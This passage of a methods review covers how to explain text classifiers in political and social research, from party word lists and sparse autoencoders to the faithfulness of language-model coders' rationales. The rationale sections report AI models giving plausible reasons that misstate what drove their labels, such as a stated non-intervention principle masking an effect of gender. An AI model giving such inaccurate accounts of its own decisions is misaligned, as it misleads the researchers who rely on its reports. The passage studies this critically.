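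A few talkative members can also shape a party's word list. In the Slovenian data, 48 right-wing members gave 1,455 speeches, an average of about 30 each. If some of a member's speeches are in the training data and others in the test data, a classifier can score well by recognising that person's habits. Evkoski and Pollak don't report keeping each member's speeches together. Saynova and colleagues warn that patterns in everyday words may come from individual frequent speakers.

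Sulollari and colleagues trained BERT five times on 22 years of Austrian speeches from nine parties, so that it never labelled a speech by someone it had seen in training. For single speeches, its F1 was only about 0.6 for each of the four largest parties, even without the shortest speeches. When the team averaged the probabilities over all of a member's speeches, the classifier identified the party of 88.6 percent of members, excluding the tenth who had spoken least. SHAP and a variant of Integrated Gradients "failed to provide meaningful insights". Each score explains the label of one speech, but this classifier's labels became reliable only after averaging over many speeches.

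Politicians also speak differently in government and in opposition. Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010) called party status a confound in classifying political text. The right's list in Slovenia includes "coalition" and the words for a male and a female minister. Centrist and centre-left parties led the government for most of those years, so these words may come from opposition members questioning ministers. A left-wing opposition would presumably use them too. In *Automating Political Bias Prediction* (2016), a study of the German Bundestag, the conservatives rarely mentioned war, unlike the opposition parties. That too could reflect either ideology or the caution of a party in power. The study warns that its word lists neglect context.

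Word scores can also reflect parliamentary routine, especially if the classifier receives only part of each speech. BERT and SloBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, and more than 60 percent of the Slovenian speeches were longer, so they were truncated. SloBERTa therefore received mostly openings, in which speakers greet their colleagues and thank the chair. This probably explains why "presiding", "thank you" and "dear" rank so high in SloBERTa's list but not in the linear classifier's, which was based on whole speeches. Sulollari and colleagues instead divided long speeches into pieces of 256 tokens and averaged the results.

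The labels used to train a classifier may come from another program. *POPOLARE* (2025), a study of populism in the Italian Senate, used Google's Gemini to label 10,840 speeches after checking it on 50 that people had labelled. The study then trained simpler classifiers on Gemini's labels and explained those classifiers. The most predictive words in such a classifier describe what Gemini labels as populist, and they describe populism itself only as far as Gemini's labels are valid.

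Finally, a word list may hold only for the texts it came from. Jacobs-Harukawa notes that the volunteers who collected the campaign advertisements were mostly liberal, and that Facebook shows different advertisements to different people. His Trump list may therefore describe how the campaign addressed people unlike its core supporters. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) found that existing classifiers of political leaning perform poorly on texts unlike their training data. *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, which compared speeches in Congress with other partisan texts, calls for "extreme caution" in interpreting classifiers across such domains. It also found that party was easy to predict, but that the scores revealed very little about ideological differences within a party.

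### Word lists as starting points for close reading

Researchers who publish such lists often defend them as a first step. Evkoski and Pollak end their analysis with the lists and invite specialists in political language to study how speakers use the words, and to confirm or debunk the ideological concepts behind them. Jacobs-Harukawa describes his scores as a way to direct a researcher's attention. This defence is reasonable, because a misleading hint does little harm if someone checks it. But Evkoski and Pollak already draw conclusions about "unity" and "nationality" in their abstract, and reading a few passages might have overturned them.

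Close reading tests a word list only if it could show that the list is wrong. Saynova and colleagues illustrate their fourth step with "labour market policy", a term from the Social Democrats' list. They quote two passages in which speakers call for a new or a good labour market policy, and take these as evidence that the classifier measures what it should. But passages by Social Democrats will tend to express Social Democratic views, whatever word a researcher searches for. A stronger test would also include passages in which Moderates use the term. "The budget bill" appears on both parties' lists, so the same term can evidently indicate either party.

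Sulollari and colleagues apply close reading to people rather than words, examining the politicians whom the classifier assigned to the wrong party. In three cases, the error was in the parliamentary data, which listed the wrong party. Ulrike Sima, a Social Democrat whose speeches the classifier labelled Green, had previously stood for the Greens. The classifier also labelled many Social Democratic ministers as members of the conservative People's Party, their coalition partner.

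One of these ministers, Claudia Schmied, gave two speeches on all-day child care. The classifier labelled the speech about parents' freedom of choice conservative and the one about social inequality Social Democratic. Political scientists look for such differences in argument, and a list of words would hardly have revealed this one, since both speeches had the same topic and speaker.

However, such explanations are easy to find afterwards. The researchers knew which party the classifier had chosen before they searched each politician's biography, and most long careers contain something that fits. For example, they suggest that it labelled two conservatives as Social Democrats because the politicians spoke about inclusion and disability. They could have tested these explanations by giving the biographies of correctly and incorrectly labelled members to a reader who did not know the predictions,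 and asking which members had ties to another party.

Researchers can test word lists in a similar way. They could draw equal numbers of passages containing "refugee" from left-wing and right-wing speeches, hide the speaker's party, and have coders record whether the speaker accepts the term, disputes it or quotes an opponent. Any difference between the two sides would be a finding about how politicians speak, regardless of what the classifier relied on.

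## Explaining labels by concepts instead of words

A list of party words doesn't show what the speakers meant by them. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, give the example of "oil companies", a phrase that marks Democrats in the US Congress but doesn't by itself show whether they attack the companies or defend them. Constructs such as blame and irony are even harder to find in single words. A speaker can blame the government without using the word "blame", and an ironic "well done" uses only words of praise. Some researchers therefore explain labels by concepts, which are ideas that fit in a short phrase, such as "criticizes oil companies". They either list the concepts before training a classifier or train a second network to find them.

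### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model uses a list of concepts defined before training. A network scores each text on every concept, and a simple function, such as a weighted sum, computes the label from those scores alone.

Suppose a model of incivility scores comments from 0 to 1 on the concepts of personal insult, contempt and threat, multiplies the scores by weights of 3, 2 and 4, and adds the results to a constant of −2. If "Did your mother help you write this?" gets 0.6 for insult, 0.9 for contempt and 0 for threat, the total is 1.6 and the probability of incivility is 0.83. A coder who disputes that the comment is an insult can set that score to 0 and see whether the label depended on it. Here the total drops to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the label changes to civil.

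As with features written by language models, the weights explain only the last step, from concept scores to label, and the scores themselves come from an opaque network. The scores can also contain information about things other than the concepts they are named after. If training adjusts both steps together, the difference between contempt scores of 0.90 and 0.93 might reflect the topic of the comment, because the topic helped to predict the label.

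Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out another restriction, which is that the list of concepts has to exist in advance. Experts choose the concepts in the original design, and a language model proposes them in newer versions. A model built around insults, contempt and threats can't reveal that the coders also objected to a dialect.

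### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds concepts without needing a list of concepts or any labels. It starts from the numbers a neural network uses to represent a word or a whole text. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The autoencoder converts them into a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, on the assumption that a large collection of texts contains thousands of concepts but any one text contains only a few.

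If x is the original list and z the longer one, a common version calculates

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂z + b₃

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset from x, multiplies the result by a table of weights, adds a constant for each feature, and replaces negative values with zero (this replacement is what ReLU means). The second line is the decoder. Each feature has its own list of numbers, as long as x. The decoder multiplies each list by the feature's value and adds up the results, plus an offset, to get x̂, a rebuilt version of x. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

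L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is λ times the sum of the feature values, where λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes nonzero values.

A small example shows the tradeoff between error and penalty. Let x be (2, 0.5), and suppose that one feature rebuilds only the first number and another only the second. With λ = 0, the best feature values are 2 and 0.5, and the error is zero. With λ = 1, those values would give a loss of 2.5. The best values are instead 1.5 and 0, with an error of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.5, for a loss of 2. The penalty has removed the weaker feature, as intended, but it has also shrunk the stronger one. Many researchers now use a version that avoids this shrinking by dropping the penalty, keeping only the K largest values and setting the rest to zero.

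Movva and colleagues use this version on text embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that each represent a whole passage. For speeches in Congress, they trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features, at most 32 of them active in any passage. The number of features affects what each one means. In their illustration, an autoencoder for restaurant reviews might have one feature for price if it has 16 features in total, but separate features for high and low prices if it has 32. Choosing the number of features is a little like deciding how many categories a codebook should have.

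### How a feature gets its name

A trained autoencoder produces numbered columns, and someone still has to work out what each one stands for. Large autoencoders have far too many features for people to do this, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces a program in which language models write the descriptions, and five techniques for scoring them. Movva and colleagues name a feature as follows:

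1. Take the texts in which the feature is active. Draw ten from the tenth with the highest values and ten from the tenth with the lowest.
2. Give both groups to a language model (GPT-4o) and ask for a concept that the first group has and the second lacks. Repeat this to get three candidate names.
3. Have a smaller model (GPT-4o-mini) judge whether each name applies to 100 texts with high values and 100 with low values.
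4. Calculate the F1 between these judgements and the two groups, and keep the name with the highest F1.

The choice of name for a feature matters a great deal. In a test on restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each of 20 features. The median F1 was 0.79 for the best names and 0.53 for the worst. Together, the best names accounted for 76 percent of the variation in star ratings, and the worst for 61 percent. One feature's best name concerned disputes over billing or refunds, while its worst concerned the restaurant's attempts to respond to complaints in general and had no significant relation to the ratings.

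Even a good name for a feature may fit only the texts where the feature's values are highest. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) show a feature whose highest values occur on mentions of nuclear weapons and whose lower values occur on international conflict in general. Another feature is most active on mentions of the space shuttle but also weakly active on "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space. A researcher who names such features from their top texts and then counts every text in which they are active will count many texts that the names don't describe.

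Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, warns that the names supplied with published autoencoders usually fit new kinds of text poorly, and has a language model write new ones from the researcher's own texts.

### Twenty hypotheses about Congress

Movva and colleagues' method, HypotheSAEs, uses named features to suggest what distinguishes two groups of texts. They applied it to speeches from the 109th Congress (2005–2007). They cut long speeches into passages of ten sentences and used 114,000 passages for training, 16,000 for choosing settings and 12,000 for the final test. After training the autoencoder without party labels, they used a logistic regression to predict the speaker's party from its 4,096 features. The regression had a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the program adjusted this penalty until 20 features remained. The language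 models then named these features.

For the final test, GPT-4o-mini marked which of the 20 named concepts occurred in each of the 12,000 unseen passages. A new regression predicted the party from these marks alone, without the autoencoder's values. Fifteen concepts were statistically significant at a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The table shows six of them, each with the share of Republican passages among those with the concept minus the share among those without it.

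| Named concept | Difference |
|---|---|
| Contains "I ask unanimous consent" | +0.30 |
| Mentions scheduling or details of Senate votes | +0.17 |
| Discusses illegal immigration | +0.15 |
| Mentions the national debt or the debt limit | −0.40 |
| Criticizes tax breaks for the wealthy | −0.44 |
| Criticizes the administration's handling of the Iraq war | −0.45 |

Given one Republican and one Democratic passage at random, the regression ranked the Republican one higher about 70 percent of the time. With an earlier study's list of 300 partisan phrases, the figure was 61 percent. When Movva and colleagues generated 100 concepts instead of 20 and added the 33 significant ones to the phrases, it was 74 percent. The concepts therefore contain information that the phrases lack. For example, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices" specifies a passage's stance, while "oil companies" gives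 only the topic.

However, as with the Slovenian word lists, much of the table may reflect who was in power rather than ideology, since Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency and so handled much of the procedure. Concept names make this problem easier to notice than a word list does, but don't solve it. Also, Movva and colleagues kept all passages from one speech in the same part of the data but don't mention doing so for speakers, so talkative members may have shaped this list too.

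*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for such circumstances when selecting features. Suppose a researcher combined these speeches with speeches made under a Democratic president. Criticism of the administration would point to Democrats in one period and Republicans in the other, and these associations could cancel out. Selecting features within each period would show that such criticism is associated with the opposition party.

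Movva and colleagues also tested the method on restaurant reviews and headlines. Across the three collections, 45 of its 60 concepts were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three competing methods. On the speeches it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. The two competitors that rely most on language models took about 10 and 15 hours and cost $11 and $70, even though they used far fewer passages. But a significant concept doesn't always reveal something new. Movva and colleagues criticize one competitor's concepts for restaurant reviews, such as disappointment with the meal, for restating the rating. Their own list includes dissatisfaction with service, staff or management, which comes close to doing the same.

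### Which part of a headline made people click

The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. Because the assignment was random, a reliable difference in clicks is an effect of the headline. Each headline is therefore a textual treatment, a text whose effect on people a researcher wants to measure. HypotheSAEs can suggest which concept in the headline affected clicks. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock tended to get more clicks than their alternatives, and headlines that asked the reader a question tended to get fewer.

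Upworthy randomised whole headlines, though, not the concepts in them. A headline about a shocking event might also mention a video, which was also associated with more clicks. The regression adjusts for the other 19 concepts but not for differences that the list doesn't cover. To find out whether surprise itself attracts readers, a researcher would have to write pairs of headlines that differ only in how surprising they are and randomise those.

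### Testing ten thousand concepts at once

Text can also be the outcome of an experiment. Carlson considers a study in which some participants receive information about a subject and everyone then describes their reaction in their own words. The researcher wants to know which concepts the information made more common in the answers. A few hundred answers are too few to train an autoencoder, so Carlson uses one that other researchers trained on a language model's internal representations. Each feature counts as present if it is active anywhere in an answer.

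This can produce about 10,000 comparisons between the two groups. Suppose that the information really changes 100 concepts and that every test uses the usual 5 percent threshold. Even if the tests find all 100, they will also flag about 5 percent of the other 9,900, or 495. About 83 percent of the 595 findings would be false.

Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as Movva and colleagues did, would lower it to 0.000005, and real effects would be hard to detect in a small study. Movva and colleagues needed to divide by only 20 because they had enough speeches to select features in one part of the data and test them in another. Carlson instead keeps all the features and limits the probability of making k or more false findings, where the researcher chooses k:

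1. Calculate the difference between the two groups for each feature.
2. Simulate chance variation. Give each participant a random number, multiply that person's deviations from the average by it, and recalculate all the statistics. Because one number applies to all of a participant's features, features that usually occur together still vary together.
3. Record the k-th largest simulated statistic, and repeat many times.
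4. Use the value that this statistic exceeds in only 5 percent of the simulations as the cut-off for the real data.

With k = 1, the probability of any false finding is at most about 5 percent. With k = 5, the cut-off is lower, so the test detects more real effects, but the results may include up to four false findings. The proofs hold only for large samples and small k. To check whether k is small enough, Carlson suggests assigning participants to imaginary groups at random. Any findings must then be false, so if there are many more than k, the chosen k is too large.

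The guarantee covers the features but not their names, so a study can establish that feature 2 became more common and still be wrong that it means "mentions politics". Carlson tests each name on held-out texts. But counting a feature as present whenever it is active at all is risky, since Kerrigan and colleagues' examples show that weak activations can differ greatly from strong ones.

### Concepts inside a trained classifier

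The studies of speeches and headlines explain differences between texts. To explain a classifier, researchers can train an autoencoder on its internal representations. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) present ClassifSAE, which trains an autoencoder on the numbers that represent each text in one of the classifier's last layers. Alongside it, they train a small linear model that must reproduce the classifier's labels from a subset of the autoencoder's features. This concentrates the features that matter for the label in that subset. A further penalty discourages features that are active in more than a tenth of the texts.

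In one of the four tasks, a fine-tuned BERT separated offensive tweets from others with 82.9 percent accuracy. Each explanation method had to find 20 concepts. In the table, recovery is the share of tweets that keep their label when a representation rebuilt from the concepts replaces the classifier's internal one. The flip rate is the share of labels that change when a concept is removed from the tweets in which it is active, averaged over the concepts. Similarity measures how alike tweets with the same concept are, according to a separate language model.

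| Method | Recovery (%) | Flip rate (%) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 99.8 | 1.8 | 0.206 |
| ConceptSHAP | 97.0 | 0.1 | 0.205 |
| HI-Concept | 99.5 | 1.7 | 0.207 |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 98.1 | 0.7 | 0.220 |
| ClassifSAE | 97.8 | 10.3 | 0.249 |

ClassifSAE's concepts influenced BERT's labels much more than those of the other methods, but ClassifSAE had the highest flip rate in only three of the seven language models that Le Bail and colleagues tested. The gain in similarity is also small, and the similarity measure probably favours concepts that are topics, because two sarcastic tweets can have quite different subjects. Le Bail and colleagues show named concepts for news and tweet sentiment but not for offensive tweets, so readers learn that removing the concepts for offensive tweets can change a label, but not what those concepts are.

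Their news example is more informative. A classifier labeled a report on Lithuania's basketball victory over the United States at the Olympics as world news instead of sport. Three concepts were active, two typical of sport and one of world news. Integrated Gradients traced the world news concept to "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. The concepts showed what kind of evidence had misled the classifier, and the word scores located it in the text.

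Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool called SAEfarer to help people find such errors. For a BERT classifier of news topics, they trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features, eight of them active for each token. That is too many features to read, so SAEfarer ranks them by the classifier's mistakes. For example, a user can choose "business" as the predicted label and "science and technology" as the true one, and SAEfarer orders the features by how often the texts that activate them have that combination of labels. The user can then read example passages for a feature, or type a new text to see whether the feature is active.

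Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability and already knew about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) each explored the classifier for half an hour. They rated the tool's usability between 70 and 90 out of 100, averaging 79, which counts as good. But they found some features impossible to interpret and others hard to reproduce with their own test texts, and one said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". They also wanted to read whole articles, because a short passage didn't always show whether the classifier or the reference label was wrong.

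The rating measures how easy the tool is to use, and the study didn't measure whether the students' conclusions about the classifier were correct. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show only correlations. A feature could accompany an error without causing it. A researcher could check this by removing the feature and seeing whether the label changes, as Le Bail and colleagues did.

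### When a classifier returns only a label

ClassifSAE and SAEfarer need access to the classifier's internal numbers, but a commercial service may return only a label such as "toxic", without a probability. Working out what such a label means from the texts that receive it is called label forensics. LIME and SHAP are of little use here because they need a probability or another score.

HypotheSAEs could do this, although Movva and colleagues designed it for other questions. A researcher would send the service thousands of varied texts and treat its labels as the outcome to predict. The autoencoder would use embeddings from a separate model, so the researcher wouldn't need the service's parameters. The program would then select and name the features that predict "toxic" and test the names on new texts. For a service with the bias that Sap and colleagues found, the named features might include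 expressions from African American English, even if nobody had suspected dialect bias.

The resulting concepts would describe which texts get the label, but not how the service assigns it. To test whether a concept affects the label, the researcher could rewrite some texts so that only that concept changes and submit both versions. The choice of texts also limits the results, because a concept that never occurs in them can't appear on the list.

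### Known and unknown concepts

Much of the serious criticism of sparse autoencoders concerns how well they detect concepts that a researcher can already name. Peng and colleagues discuss two large evaluations from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues compiled 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy, and found that classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's representations. Wu and colleagues tested detection of 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, beat the autoencoder. This is not surprising, since the rebuilt representation can't contain more information about a text than the original representation. After these results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave the technique lower priority.

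Another criticism is that the concepts may change from one training run to another. Paulo and Belrose reported this problem in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025). Two teams could therefore analyse the same speeches and publish different lists of concepts. In October 2026, *Beyond SAEs* proposed a different form of sparse coding to find concepts consistently. Carlson is less worried, and argues that features are similar enough across autoencoders to make it hard to get a desired result by choosing among them. A research team can check this by training several autoencoders on its own data and reporting only the concepts that recur.

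Peng and colleagues reply to the first criticism by distinguishing two uses of autoencoders. They accept that there are better tools for detecting a known concept, such as insults. But a researcher who wants to know which of countless possible concepts predict clicks or political party needs a manageable list of candidates, which an autoencoder can supply. The concept may be familiar, like surprise, as long as the researcher didn't already know that it predicts the outcome. Errors also matter less in this second use, because the researcher can then label the texts for the concept directly, without the autoencoder. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* supports this view, reporting that autoencoder features were cheaper and more reliable than language models on four tasks that involve analysing collections of texts.

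The reply is convincing about false discoveries but less so about missed ones, because no later check can reveal a concept that the autoencoder never learned. When Movva and colleagues predicted clicks on headlines, the AUC (the measure behind the 70 percent for speeches) was 0.08 lower with all the autoencoder's features than with the original embeddings, so the features missed something that helped to predict clicks. Peng and Movva also led both the reply and one of its two main success stories, so independent tests would be more convincing.

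For a study of incivility, this suggests using an ordinary classifier or a prompted model to label the comments, and an autoencoder to search for what else the labels depend on. Language models still name the concepts and mark them in new texts, so a research team would have to compare a sample of those marks with its coders' judgements before publishing.

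## Language models as coders: their stated reasons and the rules they follow

Researchers can also ask a prompted model to explain a label. The written rationale costs almost nothing to generate and resembles a note that a human coder might write. It can help justify the label even if it doesn't describe how the model arrived at it. To find out which rules a model follows, researchers have therefore begun to change its instructions and see how this affects the labels.

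### Reasons before and after the label

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written, so the order of label and reason matters. If the prompt asks for the label first, the reason can't influence the label because it doesn't exist yet. After writing "uncivil", for example, the model is likely to continue with an argument for that label. If the prompt asks for the reason first, which is called chain-of-thought prompting, the reason can affect the label, but it doesn't have to. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before they have written much of their reasoning.

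*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith 2024) includes a typical example of a model's stated reason. Halterman and Keith gave Mistral-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, a codebook on political violence in Pakistan and a report about schoolboys whose demonstration ended in scuffles and gunfire with a paramilitary force. The prompt asked for only a label, but the model wrote "violent political demonstration" and added an explanation that repeated the codebook's definition almost word for word. When they tested the same model on the same codebook, its labels depended heavily on the names of the categories, so it may not have applied the definition as its explanation implied.

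*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt a language model's explanations of its own labels. The model writes them by the same process as it writes labels, with no information about how it made the prediction. It may produce coherent but misleading reasons because of bias, invention or a tendency to please the user. Asking for an explanation may also change the label, so a team that labels a million comments without rationales and then requests rationales for 500 of them may be explaining a slightly different classifier. The team can check by counting how many of the 500 labels changed.

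Wang's paper is about using language models to explain why people make the decisions they do, but its argument also applies to labels. Wang distinguishes predicting a decision, writing a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires an account that identifies what actually produced the decision. A program that predicts decisions from accidental correlations, combined with another that writes persuasive reasons for those predictions, would do well at the first two but explain nothing. Wang cites experiments in which people did something similar, giving convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly swapped.

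Wang allows that a good rationale may suggest a hypothesis. To count as an explanation, though, it must pass a test that someone making up reasons after the fact would fail. One such test compares the model's own reasons with those written by an outsider who saw only the decision.

### Whether a stated reason predicts the next label

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests models' explanations of their own answers on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Suppose a model labels "The minister is an idiot" uncivil and gives the reason that the comment insults a person. An observer would expect it to label "The policy is idiotic" civil. If it labels that uncivil too, the reason was misleading.

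In the experiment, an observer (another language model) saw a question, the first model's answer, and a second question that differed slightly. It guessed the first model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues then calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the observer is right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30 percent, which means the observer makes 30 percent fewer errors with the explanation.

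One study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Five other models acted as observers and tried to predict each model's answers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. But in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle that one should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A social scientist who read only the stated principle would have missed the effect of gender.

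The 18 models belong to five families, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. The difference was small, however. For OpenAI's models, the gain was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with the other models' explanations, so about nine tenths of the benefit came from having any sensible reason for the answer.

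The results are encouraging, but they come mostly from short lists of facts about a person, with one or two facts changed between questions. Comments and speeches are much less structured. The gain also varied by subject, from 42.8 percent for diabetes to 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas, and judging incivility is probably closer to moral dilemmas. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) does study text classification. It compares models' explanations with the evidence that a transparent linear classifier finds in the same texts, and reports systematic differences between the explanations of correct and incorrect labels. A match with the linear classifier's evidence shows that an explanation points to informative words, but it does not show that the language model used those words, because the linear classifier is a different program.

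### Wording that gives away wrong labels

Rationales may help find errors even if they are unfaithful. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of mathematics lessons. Trained educators had labelled each utterance for teaching moves, such as restating a student's answer or pressing for reasoning. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the utterances from written definitions and gave a short reason for each move they found, producing 30,300 labels with rationales.

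The researchers converted each rationale into word counts that give more weight to rare words. They trained five conventional classifiers on 24,190 rationales to predict, from the rationale without the utterance, whether the model's label matched the educators' label, and tested them on the other 6,110. The best, a random forest, was right 81.1 percent of the time and had an F1 of 0.83 (precision 0.807, recall 0.854). These figures imply that the class they describe made up about 54 percent of the test data. Always guessing that class would have given 54 percent accuracy and an F1 of 0.70, so the gain in accuracy is a better measure of how well the wording predicts a match than the F1 is.

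Ahtisham and colleagues then looked for words that distinguished rationales for correct labels from rationales for wrong ones. Rationales for wrong labels contained more hedges, such as "might" and "could", and more words like "think" and "realize". They were also longer for most types of move. Rationales for correct labels contained more causal words, such as "because", but the rates were only 0.18 per 100 words for correct labels and 0.12 for wrong ones. At 22 words per rationale, even the higher rate is about one causal word in every 25 rationales, which is too rare to help with most labels. Words such as "but" and "however" did not distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

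Hedging words in a model's rationale may indicate the kind of utterance that is hard for models to label, though the paper interprets them as the model expressing uncertainty. In the paper's own example, the rationale for a wrong label describes the teacher as "clarifying the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". Here "might" is part of the idea being discussed in the classroom and doesn't express the model's confidence in the label.

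Some of the accuracy may also come from what the rationale is about. A reason containing "verbatim" almost certainly accompanies the label for restating, and if models usually get that label right, the random forest can learn to predict that it is correct regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Separate classifiers for each type of move reached an F1 of 0.86 for pressing for accuracy but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning and 0.46 for getting students to relate to each other's ideas. The researchers also split the labels at random and don't mention keeping different models' labels for the same utterance together, so some test rationales may describe the same utterances as rationales in the training set.

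Without assuming that the rationales are faithful, Ahtisham and colleagues propose using them to sort labels, so that a team accepts the safe ones and sends the doubtful ones to human coders. This requires a large set of human labels for training, and it may get harder as models improve. The random forest's F1 was above 0.85 for labels from o3 and GPT-5 but 0.75 for those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose wrong rationales looked more like its right ones.

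### Elephants, nameless categories and swapped definitions

None of this shows whether a model applies the researcher's codebook. That matters because codebooks can define the same word differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or a cause as protests, while CAMEO, another widely used coding scheme, excludes them. A model that uses the everyday meaning of "protest" instead could agree fairly well with labels made under either definition without measuring either concept.

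To study this, Halterman and Keith collected three real codebooks: one with 8 categories of American protest events, one with 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan, and one with 142 categories for sentences in party manifestos. They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and dropped one after it did badly on the simplest tests. The table describes their seven tests, which they ran on the violence codebook.

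| What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|
| Checks that the model returns only labels from the codebook | Three of four models did well |
| Gives the model a definition copied from the codebook and asks for its label | Three of four did well |
| Gives it the codebook's own examples | Three of four did well |
| Changes the order of the categories | All four changed some labels |
| Adds an arbitrary exclusion to the codebook | Both models tested did poorly |
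| Replaces the names with "LABEL_1" and so on | Both did worse |
| Swaps the names among the definitions | Both did worse |

For the arbitrary exclusion, the researchers added a note to a category's entry saying that it does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, a model had to be right in all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document. Real codebooks depend on exclusions of this kind, which ordinary validation can easily overlook because most texts don't test them.

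Halterman and Keith also deleted parts of the codebook. With the full codebook, Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.53 on the violence reports, and most deletions lowered it. But the model did better with the category names alone than with the names and their definitions. Its mistakes on the other codebooks fit this pattern. It labelled a sentence in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It also labelled an event a rally because the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence, even though the text matched the definition of a demonstration.

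These were small models from 2024, and Halterman and Keith expected newer ones to score higher. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise version of the swapping test on the same three datasets. They attached each definition to a different name and recorded whether the model's label fitted the new definition, the original one or neither. The table shows the percentages for Mistral-7B, averaged over ten rearrangements and 1,000 texts per dataset, and for Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times as large, on 200 texts and one rearrangement.

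| Dataset | Model | Fits new definition | Fits original | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events | Mistral-7B | 10.8 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 | 57.0 | 18.5 |
| Political violence | Mistral-7B | 12.9 | 20.9 | 66.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 | 45.0 | 30.5 |
| Manifesto sentences | Mistral-7B | 3.2 | 30.3 | 66.5 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |

The larger model followed the new definitions more often on two of the datasets and never on the third. In all six rows, labels fitted the original meaning more often than the new one.

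In a swapped codebook, though, the entry for "rally" might describe a march, and a sensible coder might assume that someone had made a mistake. The prompt doesn't specify whether the name or the definition takes precedence. Hiding the names avoids this conflict. Tai and Li (2026), who also co-wrote the swapping study, did this with Llama-3.3-70B in *When F1 Is Not Enough*. The average F1 over all categories fell only from 0.72 to 0.69 on the violence reports, and rose from 0.71 to 0.72 on a second codebook. So a fairly large model can label texts from definitions alone, but models usually follow the names when the two conflict.

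Category names can make a model's labels worse even in an ordinary codebook. Hiding the name of the riot category raised Llama's F1 for it from 0.67 to 0.80, on a sample with 50 riot reports. The violence codebook counts any violent clash between two sizeable groups as a riot, including a fight between rival student organisations. Many people would not call that a riot, and with the name in the prompt the model missed almost half of the codebook's riots. Researchers can guard against this by giving unusual constructs neutral names, or at least by comparing the labels with and without the names.

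### What training and examples teach the model

When a model follows a codebook poorly, researchers usually train it on hand-coded texts. Halterman and Keith did this by adjusting a small share of the parameters of Mistral-7B. F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82 on the violence reports, from 0.65 to 0.72 on protest events and from 0.15 to 0.38 on manifesto sentences. But higher agreement with old labels doesn't mean the model has learned to apply the codebook's definitions. Mishra and colleagues trained two models on each dataset and repeated the swapping test. Labels that fitted the original definitions became more common in all six cases, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points, while those that fitted the new definitions increased reliably in only one case, by 2.0 points.

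Another remedy is to show the model similar texts that people have already labelled. For each report of political violence, Mishra and colleagues added the 20 most similar reports from the training data to the prompt, and Mistral-7B's F1 on the test data rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Most of the gain came from the labels of these similar reports. A program that gave each report the most common label among the same 20 achieved 93 percent of the improvement without a language model or codebook.

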